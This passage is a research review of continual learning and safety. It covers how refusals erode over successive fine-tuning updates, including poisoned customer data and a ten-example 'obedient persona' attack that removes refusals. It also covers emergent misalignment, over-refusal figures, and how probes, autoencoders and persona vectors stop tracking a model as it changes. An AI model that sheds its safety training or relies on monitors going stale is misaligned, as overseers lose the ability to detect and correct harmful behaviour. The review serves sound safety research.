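Richard Sutton, who helped develop continual backpropagation, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for lasting learning, which also needs a random component.

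The published experiments support this only in part. On the ImageNet tasks, L2 regularization alone, which has no random component, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The CIFAR-100 experiment continued training on the old classes so that forgetting would not interfere, so it does not show that the algorithm prevents forgetting. It is also unclear how well replacing units works in language models. In Liu and Mou's language tasks, ReDo, another method that resets dormant units, helped little. One possible reason they cite is that the smooth activation functions in these networks rarely let a unit become completely inactive.

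The opposing view, close to Stephanie Chan's on forgetting, is that large models with adapters and replay can mostly avoid losing plasticity. According to the formula above, greater size only delays the loss. Adapters help as long as each one starts from the same frozen weights, because the model is then as plastic for the tenth adapter as it was for the first. But the tenth adapter then includes nothing that the other nine learned. If engineers merge each adapter into the main weights to keep what it learned, the starting point changes every time and plasticity can decline again.

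Replay works well against forgetting. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with enough capacity can even use text it generates itself as the old data. That evidence comes mostly from models of up to 46 million weights learning a single new task. Retraining only the output layer can also reverse some forgetting. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models on 5 to 15 classification tasks in a row and then retrained only that layer. For methods that used replay or imitated the earlier model, this closed 96% to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks at once, compared with about three quarters for plain fine-tuning.

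But protecting old knowledge can make new learning harder. Kim and colleagues measured how well the models' internal features separated the classes, and found that methods that preserved the old tasks better tended to gain less on new ones (an average correlation of −0.74). *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that image classifiers learned new classes less well the more old examples they replayed. Heavy replay also raised the loss on the current month's data in the TiC-LM experiments.

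Resetting all of a language model's weights doesn't look like a good alternative to continuing to train it. In *FIRE* (2026), a model with 100 million weights lost some plasticity by training on a small Wikipedia collection before a much larger web collection. Resetting all its weights before the second stage did no better than keeping them, because the model lost more from discarding what it had learned than it gained from the restored plasticity.

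## Experiments on safety behaviour under further training

Tests of forgetting and plasticity mostly measure how well a model predicts text or answers questions. A chat model has also learned to refuse certain requests and to avoid repeating falsehoods. It learned these behaviours late in training, from a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, and the ordinary data used in a later update contains little that would maintain them.

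Researchers mostly study refusals, because they are easy to count. They send the model a list of harmful requests, and a second model judges whether each answer complies. The share of requests the model complies with is called the attack success rate, or harmful compliance. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of 0%, so some studies also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. These harmless requests usually sound dangerous, like a question about how to kill a Python process.

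### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a customer with no bad intentions can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the most harmful grade:

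| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | After | Llama-2: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Ten harmful examples, five passes | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Ten examples of an obedient persona, ten passes | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The obedient-persona examples contained nothing harmful and taught the model only a new name and the habit of saying it would obey.

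With 500 refusals mixed into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. That was still more than three times the original rate, and adding 1,000 refusals did no better. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that the new data may teach it to favour helpfulness over caution, since Alpaca contains an answer to every instruction.

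### Several updates in a row

In the newest replication, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another, with 5,000 examples of each. They tested all six possible orders. On average, harmful compliance rose from 52% to 69% for Mistral and from 6% to 34% for Llama. Gemma had the smallest increase, from 2% to 9%. All three models ended with higher harmful compliance than they started with in every order.

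The order of training made a large difference. When Llama trained on the science questions first, its harmful compliance reached only 10%, but when they came last it ended at 48% on average. Some updates undid part of the earlier damage. In one sequence, training on code lowered Mistral's harmful compliance from 73% to 58%. Safety also declined without a change of subject. Training on three successive portions of the same code dataset raised harmful compliance by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama. CodeBot, which mostly sees code, would therefore not be safe just because its data stay on one subject.

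Llama refused fewer requests overall after the updates, including harmless ones. In a hard over-refusal test, its refusal rate fell from 72% to 12%.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tracked the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat through five updates, on medicine, law, code, finance and science. Its safety score, an average of measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 after successive updates. The losses grew from 13 to 18 points over the first three updates and then shrank, which the researchers attribute to the refusal rate nearing a floor. Unlike in the other study, order hardly mattered, and all six orders of the first three subjects ended with scores between 40.5 and 44.9.

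The two studies' scores are hard to reconcile. Guo and colleagues give Mistral-7B-Instruct a safety score of 88.7 before any update. If the model complied with 52% of harmful requests, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured, its score would be at most 83 even with perfect truthfulness and no bias. The studies used different judges and perhaps different versions of the model, so their scores are only comparable within each study. Both found that safety fell after updates, as did *RefusalGuard* (2026), which reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after one update on grade-school mathematics.

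There is less evidence about honesty. Guo and colleagues include it in their score through TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The test covers only a small part of what people mean by honesty, because a model could do well on it and still deceive a user about what it had done.

### Lost safety as forgetting

If lost safety is a kind of forgetting, the standard remedies for forgetting should help. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this for fine-tuning as a service, where a company makes a model safe, a customer uploads data, and the company fine-tunes and hosts the result. They treated safety training as the first task and training on the customer's data as the second. They trained three base models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B) on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless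 requests that only sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned each model once, on mathematics, film reviews or Python code. In the poisoned version, a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful requests with compliant answers.

The most reliable method was dark experience replay (DER). It stores a few hundred safety examples together with the model's logits, the raw scores that it gave each possible next token before the update. The training loss is then

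$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

where z is the stored logits for a safety example x and f_θ(x) is the current model's logits. The second term grows whenever the model starts to respond differently to the stored requests. For Llama-2-7B, harmful compliance after the update was:

| Method | Mathematics | Reviews | Code | Mathematics, poisoned | Reviews, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
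|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

Another replay method had a slightly lower rate of harmful compliance than DER on clean data, but it lowered accuracy on the reviews by 8 points, whereas DER lowered accuracy by at most 3 points on any clean task. LwF's rates are identical with and without poison, which looks like a copying error. In a further test with 20% poison in the mathematics data, LwF's rate rose to 56% while DER's stayed at 3.5%. DER also cut harmful compliance on the mathematics task in the other two models, from 84% to 7% for Mistral and from 79% to 4% for Gemma. But in the poisoned tests, DER made Llama refuse 9% to 16% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% after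 ordinary fine-tuning.

These models had only a light safety training, which may be easier both to erase and to preserve than a commercial model's. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used models that their developers had already trained as assistants, and they separated two things that replay can do. One version trains the model on written refusals and helpful answers, while DER only asks it to reproduce its original logits. With 500 stored examples, the averages over three task orders were:

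| After three updates | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

DER preserves the original model's behaviour, whether safe or unsafe. It works very well in *Unforgotten Safety* because that study's starting models were already safe, but it leaves Mistral complying with nearly half of all harmful requests because Mistral did so from the start. Training on written answers can make a model safer than it was, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Storing more harmless examples and fewer harmful ones reduced these refusals somewhat. Mistral's code score stayed between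 53 and 54 under all the methods, so scores on the new tasks would not have revealed the problem. The methods that best preserved the model's internal "refusal direction" did not have the lowest rates of compliance with harmful requests.

In a model that keeps learning, DER would also preserve any mistakes in the stored examples, such as a refusal to explain how a port scanner works.

### Filtering the data and restricting the change

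Some methods need no stored safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, leave out the training examples that would change the model most. For each example they compute the size of the gradient,

$$G_i = \lVert\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\theta)\rVert$$

which measures how strongly the example pushes on the weights. In each batch they first discard examples with unusually high or low loss, then train only on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Examples with large gradients often have very short answers, whereas a chat model normally writes long ones. Training on them moved the models' outputs back towards those of the pretrained model, before it had learned to be an assistant.

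The experiments updated three models on four datasets in a row. Compared with ordinary training, selecting training examples by gradient size reduced harmful compliance, averaged over the four stages, from 37% to 10% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44% to 18% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 6% for Qwen3-4B. Using less data explains only part of this, because training on a random 20% of the examples gave rates of 31%, 32% and 12%. TruthfulQA scores were about 3 to 4 points higher than after ordinary training. The averages don't show whether the damage was still growing at the fourth update. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

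Other methods restrict what an update can do. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from a layer that multiplies its input h by weights W and applies a function f. To a first approximation, training changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\right)$$

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The output can change because the layer's own weights changed (ΔW) or because earlier layers now send it something different (Δh), so a limit on one leaves the other open. To limit ΔW, they record the inputs that harmful requests produce at each protected layer and remove the part of every update that would act on those inputs. To limit Δh, they identify features that are active when the model refuses and penalise changes in them. After one update, the average share of harmful answers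 was 10% instead of 66% for Llama-3-8B and 24% instead of 64% for Mistral-7B, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Peng and colleagues compute the protected directions once, on the original model, so the directions could go out of date over a long series of updates. Guo and colleagues use a similar restriction on the adapter's weights but recompute it after every update. Skipping that step lowered their score from 85.2 to 80.1 after three updates. They also test the model on 200 harmful requests after each update and briefly retrain it if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. After five updates the score was 81.6, compared with 24.9 for ordinary training and 50.9 when a tenth of the training data were safety examples. The protected model still lost about 2 points per update. If that rate continued, a month of nightly updates would lower the score by 59 points.

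The studies differ in how many updates they apply one after another:

| Study | Updates in a row | Protection tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 1 | Mixing in refusals |
| Alssum and colleagues | 1 | DER and other remedies for forgetting |
| Peng and colleagues | 1 | Limits on weights and activations |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 3 | Written answers, DER or both |
| Bach and colleagues | 4 | Filtering by gradient |
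| Guo and colleagues | Up to 5 | Limits on weights, testing and repair |

An assistant that trained every night would, within a week, go through more rounds of training than the longest of these sequences. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo are open models with 2 to 9 billion weights.

### Learning from one's own answers

All the updates so far were supervised, meaning that the model learned to imitate answers written by someone else. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this with on-policy reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own answers when they were correct. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with many settings, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models scored nearly as well as before on the unrelated benchmarks, while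 the supervised models' scores fell much more.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task's questions had moved from the original model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

Here τ is the new task, π₀ is the original model and π is the updated one. In a small image task, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure, but the divergence explained 71% of the variation for the language models.

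A variant of the image task shows why the source of the training answers matters. Suppose a network must say whether a digit is even, and any even number counts as correct. For one picture, it answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% and "7" 20%. Rewarding correct answers eliminates "7" and raises "4" to 75% and "2" to 25%. Training on labels that always say "2" is equally accurate but makes the network abandon its usual answer, "4". The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. This is KL taken in the other direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that the benefit isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting.

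CodeBot would learn from its own text when a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, and from the programmer's text when the programmer rewrites one. By this argument, rewrites should cause more forgetting than accept-or-reject decisions.

It is less clear that refusals would benefit. The experiments measured general abilities and rewarded correct answers, whereas users may reward an assistant for complying with requests it should refuse. Bach and colleagues also tried penalising divergence from the original model, but harmful compliance in Qwen2.5 only fell from 37% to 34%. Their penalty may have been too weak, or staying close to the original model on mathematics questions may do little to preserve its answers to harmful requests, which DER protects directly.

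### Narrow training with broad effects

Forgetting can't explain every change in behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly far outside it. In their best-known experiment, models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) lists this result alongside evidence that models can pick up behavioural traits from seemingly unrelated training data. In the obedient-persona experiment, training on ten harmless conversations had a similarly broad effect, making GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any harmful request.

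A developer who chooses the training data can look for such examples, although this isn't easy. Neither the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried nor their GPT-4 judge flagged the obedient-persona data. After deployment, there may be nobody choosing the training data. Programmers in a hurry might accept hundreds of CodeBot's suggestions that work but leave a database open to attack. Each one would enter the next night's training as an approved answer, and a filter for harmful language wouldn't flag it. It is unknown whether this would be enough to cause emergent misalignment, because ordinary logs would also contain plenty of good code.

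Testing the model thoroughly before it starts to learn can't rule this out. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proves that passing a fixed set of black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers, cannot guarantee its behaviour after an update. An operator can repeat the tests after each update, and the 200-request check that Guo and colleagues used took only about five minutes. That check would detect whether CodeBot had begun to help with plainly harmful requests, but not whether it had begun to recommend insecure code.

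## Measurements of model internals across checkpoints

A test of a model's answers only detects failures that somebody thought to test for, so interpretability researchers also look for changes inside the network. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In a checkpoint study, researchers load several saved versions of one model, give them the same text and compare their losses, weights or activations.

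Most of these studies use two families of open models. The Pythia models, released in 2023 by the research group EleutherAI, range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same text in the same order. Each comes with 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The OLMo models, first released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, also come with their training data and checkpoints. OLMo-1B was trained on 3 trillion tokens. These training runs have ended, so researchers studying a checkpoint already know how the model turned out.

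The simplest comparison needs only two checkpoints and a fixed set of examples. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, take the change Δℓ in each token's loss between two checkpoints and measure how far the changes cancel:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

In small language models, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 when the fall in loss abruptly slowed early in training. The same measure works on a model that keeps learning. For example, an update to Llama-3.1-8B corrected 8.2% of its true/false answers about older news and made 8.5% wrong, which gives a D of 0.98 because the gains and losses almost cancel. Methods that look further inside the network need more than the answers from before and after an update.

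### Progress measures

On some tasks, a model's test score stays poor for a long time and then improves suddenly. A progress measure is a number that changes steadily while the score is still poor. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) defines two such measures for a one-layer network that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later got new sums right, a delay known as grokking.

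"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" first works out the circuit in a finished network, meaning the set of parts that together do the task. The network represents each number as a set of angles, using five of 56 possible frequencies, and adds numbers by adding their angles. The paper then applies two measures to earlier checkpoints: the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the output, and the loss when only those five are removed. The network memorised answers for about the first 1,400 passes through the data, built the circuit until about pass 9,400, and had cleared away the memorised answers by about pass 14,000. Test loss fell sharply only in that last period, after most of the circuit was in place.

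The method needs a final model and a fixed task. Nobody could have computed either measure during training, because the frequencies a network settles on depend on its starting weights. For the learning CodeBot, researchers could work out how a circuit operates in the January version and check each month how much the model still depends on it. They would see the old circuit decay but would miss a new one forming beside it.

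### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how freely the weights can move near a checkpoint without raising the loss. A low value means that many changes make almost no difference, so the model is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests. The usual estimate is

$$\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

Here w* is the checkpoint's weights, L is the average loss on n examples, and β is usually 1/log n. E averages over weights near w*, sampled so that those with a low loss come up more often. If the loss rises like x² when one weight moves a distance x, that weight adds ½ to λ. If the loss rises like x⁴, which is flatter near the bottom, the weight adds ¼, and if the loss doesn't change, the weight adds nothing. Lau and colleagues, who introduced this estimator in 2023, checked it on simplified networks with known values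 of λ and up to 100 million weights. Researchers plot λ over a training run and look for sudden changes, which may mark a reorganisation of the network.

The formula needs no final model, but it assumes that the loss is fixed and that the checkpoint is at a local minimum. If the loss could still fall by Δ nearby, the sampled weights move toward that lower loss, and the estimate becomes roughly λ − nβΔ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a checkpoint with a loss 0.001 above the minimum gets an estimate about 72 too low. The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

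A model that keeps learning rarely meets both conditions. If engineers compute λ on each week's new data, the loss function changes every week, and λ can change for that reason alone. If they always use January's data, the loss function stays fixed, but by June the weights are probably no longer near a minimum of it. They could train a copy on the January data until it settles near a minimum, but they would be measuring the copy rather than the deployed model.

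### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Other studies follow individual concepts. A layer's activations mix many concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than a layer has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. Researchers infer what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most. One feature might respond to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers".

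If researchers fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, feature 512 in one has nothing to do with feature 512 in another. Matching them up is error-prone, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), because even autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. For *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted one to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints:

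$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b\Big) \qquad\quad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^{\theta}$$

Here a^θ(x) is checkpoint θ's activation on a token x, and σ sets weak features to zero. All the checkpoints share the feature strengths f(x), but each has its own decoder. Training penalises long decoder directions, so if a checkpoint doesn't use a feature, the feature's direction in that checkpoint's decoder shrinks towards zero. The direction's length therefore shows how strongly the checkpoint represents the feature.

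Most features in Pythia-160M started to form around step 1,000. Their directions after that point were nearly at right angles to their earlier ones, and then rotated only gradually. Most features that emerged during training were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. Simple features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

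Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time. Pythia-1B's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off, but the features behind its choices kept changing. They estimated how much removing each feature would hurt these choices at each checkpoint. For a feature that detects nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", 0% of the total effect across three checkpoints was at 1 billion tokens, 18% at 4 billion and 82% at 286 billion.

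Fitting a crosscoder doesn't require a final model, but it does require every checkpoint at once, plus a fixed sample of text. A new checkpoint has no encoder or decoder in the old dictionary. Engineers could fit a new decoder and leave the features alone, but then the dictionary would have no entry for a concept the model had just learned. If they refit everything, old features may change their meaning. With 98,304 features, each checkpoint of Pythia-160M also adds about 151 million weights to the crosscoder, nearly as many as the model itself has. Bayazit and colleagues report that fitting a smaller crosscoder for a 1-billion-weight model takes about 6 hours on one GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. They also picked which checkpoints to compare after seeing the whole accuracy curve, which isn't possible while a model is still learning.

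*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) goes back to using a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint. It pairs features from neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly they activate on the same text, and accepts pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5. The method could run indefinitely because it only needs the last two checkpoints, but matching errors would build up. If 1% of the matches failed each night, only 2.6% of the features would have an unbroken record after a year, even if all of them still existed.

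### What further training can do to a feature

It is cheaper to fit a tool on one checkpoint and keep using it. Whether it still works depends on what later training does to the features it reads. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe two basic changes: a feature's direction can rotate, and it can fade as its vector gets shorter. They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature i, with vector φ_i, by its allocated capacity:

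$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features of equal length are 60° apart, each has a capacity of 0.8, and if one of them shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers can't recover a feature's lost capacity. But if a feature rotates without overlapping the others, the information is still there and later layers only need to adjust how they read it. This may be why Kim and colleagues could undo so much forgetting by retraining only the output layer.

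In their simplified model, a feature that the new task never uses doesn't change, while one that the new task uses in a conflicting way changes most. Weight decay, however, slowly weakens even unused features. The same weight decay that helped Han and colleagues' models learn new tasks could therefore make a model lose its ability to do some old ones.

A monitoring tool fitted in January does not adjust as the model continues to learn. If a feature rotates and the rest of the network adapts to it, the model behaves as before, but the tool stops working.

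### Probes

A linear probe is the simplest such tool. It computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, using fixed weights, and, for example, flags a request as harmful if the sum is above a threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models using 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that deliberately contain the same kinds of alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models trained from the same base: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

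The table gives the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It also gives the angle by which the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated:

| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on reasoning model | Rotation | AUC on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
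| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The probes worked about as well as before. If the scores are normally distributed and only the direction changes, a rotation of θ multiplies the separation between the two groups by cos θ. A 35° rotation keeps 82% of the separation, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.89. The probes on the reasoning models did better, keeping 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

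The alarm threshold transferred less well. On a separate set of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, the probes flagged 29% to 42% with the base models and 38% to 68% with the reasoning models. An operator who kept the same threshold after a model update might see far more alarms even if harmful requests had not increased. Some probes were not much better than a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The probes' AUCs on the separate set ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, and the classifier's was 0.64.

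These models had one large round of further training, not hundreds of small ones. If nightly updates each rotated the direction by 1° in unrelated ways, it would turn by only about 19° in a year, within the range Tsatsos tested. If they all rotated it the same way, it would be at right angles to the probe after three months, and the probe would do no better than guessing.

### Autoencoders that go stale

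Sparse autoencoders transfer less consistently from base models to chat models. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For Mistral-7B, an autoencoder fitted to the base model preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for one fitted to the chat model. For the first Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues found reconstruction 7% to 8% worse across several pairs of models. The base model's features were still relevant in the chat model but active in different patterns.

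A model's features can change a lot while its activations seem almost unchanged. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task. In a late layer, the average cosine similarity between the old and new activations was still 0.960, where 1 means they point the same way. When a frozen autoencoder converted the same activations into features, the similarity was only 0.557 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509). In an early layer, the feature similarity was 0.874.

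The first figure probably understates the change, because a few very large values dominate raw activations and can hide changes in the rest. The second may overstate it, because features switch off completely below a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can make one disappear. Neither figure measures whether the model's behaviour changed in a way that matters.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested an autoencoder over several updates. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each on about 5 million tokens written by the previous round's model. They trained a control series on the same amount of human text. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity on human text was 2.13 times the control's. Compared with the control, the original autoencoder fitted the self-trained models worse with every round. In Gemma,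 this gap was small in an early layer and large in a late one.

They explain the effect with a simplified autoencoder that keeps only the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and the autoencoder keeps only the first. Its error is 1. If the pattern then rotates by an angle θ and the autoencoder stays the same, the error becomes

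$$1 + (9-1)\sin^2\theta$$

At 30° the error is 3, and refitting brings it back to 1. If the activations grow equally in all directions instead, refitting doesn't help.

Refitting the real autoencoders after each round closed most of the gap in reconstruction. But in Pythia, information that had been in one or two features remained spread over many. A classifier that used all the features still identified a text's topic or language about as well as in the control, while one that used only the best few did not. Good reconstruction doesn't prevent this, because a set of directions can rotate within the space it covers and still rebuild the activations exactly. A signal that was entirely in feature A may then be half in A and half in B, so an engineer who monitors only feature A would miss part of it. Gemma didn't show the same lasting effect.

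Training only on a model's own output is an extreme case, and Gupte and colleagues mostly report gaps between the two series. Their results therefore don't show how quickly an autoencoder becomes outdated when a model keeps learning from human text.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed such vectors for traits including flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. They gave a model opposing instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Adding the vector during use strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

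They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on many datasets and measured how far each fine-tuning run shifted the activations along the original model's vectors. The shifts correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned models showed each trait (0.76 to 0.97), so the vectors remained useful after one round of training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes such measurements during training. At every checkpoint, it records the model's position along seven of the base model's trait directions, averaged over 115 neutral prompts, and uses the drift to predict how misaligned the model has become.

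There is less evidence on whether old vectors still steer a model after further training. A direction can still detect a behaviour that it no longer controls. Tsatsos also cites Anthropic's 2024 work on models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour, where a direction that detected the behaviour in one model generally worked in others trained from the same base, but not in models with a different base.

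### How deeply fine-tuning changes a network

Tools built for an earlier checkpoint may keep working after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often changes little inside the model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small networks whose original abilities they knew exactly. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, the network had usually kept it and learned a thin "wrapper" over it, and a few steps of training on a related task brought the ability back.

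Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how a language model tracks which object is in which box. Fine-tuning on mathematics made the model better at this, but the same circuit was mainly responsible for the tracking before and after. With the fine-tuned weights, the original model's circuit alone outperformed the whole original model.

The amount of change depends on the kind of training. Tsatsos found that after DeepSeek's supervised fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the new activations and the base model's ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. For models trained only by reinforcement learning, it was at least 0.9998. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. In Chopra's experiments, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the change in an early layer but at most 33% in a late one.

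Refusals may be an exception. A 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Tsatsos summarises, found that some kinds of post-training produce a separate refusal mechanism instead of strengthening an existing one. If a model's refusals are only a shallow change, further training could easily remove them and leave the harmful abilities intact. All these studies compare a model before and after only one round of training.

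### A fixed reference instead of an endpoint

The next table lists what each method requires:

| Method | Final model? | Data that must stay fixed | Checkpoints needed | Problem when learning never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling loss changes | No | Test examples | Any two | Doesn't reveal what changed inside |
| Progress measures | Yes | The task | The final one and earlier ones | No finished circuit to work back from |
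| Local learning coefficient | No, but a checkpoint near a minimum | The loss function | One at a time | The loss changes, or the minimum moves away |
| Crosscoder | No | A sample of text | All of them together | New checkpoints require refitting |
| Matched autoencoders | No | A sample of text | Two neighbours | Matching errors build up |
| Probes and persona vectors | No | Labelled or contrasting prompts | A reference and the current one | Directions rotate and thresholds shift |
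| Frozen autoencoder | No | A sample of text | A reference and the current one | No entries for new features |

Most of these methods need only the text that researchers feed into the model, so researchers can keep using the same thousand prompts however much the training data change. The lack of an endpoint is a harder problem. One solution is to choose a checkpoint that evaluators have examined thoroughly, such as CodeBot's January version, and measure every later version against it.

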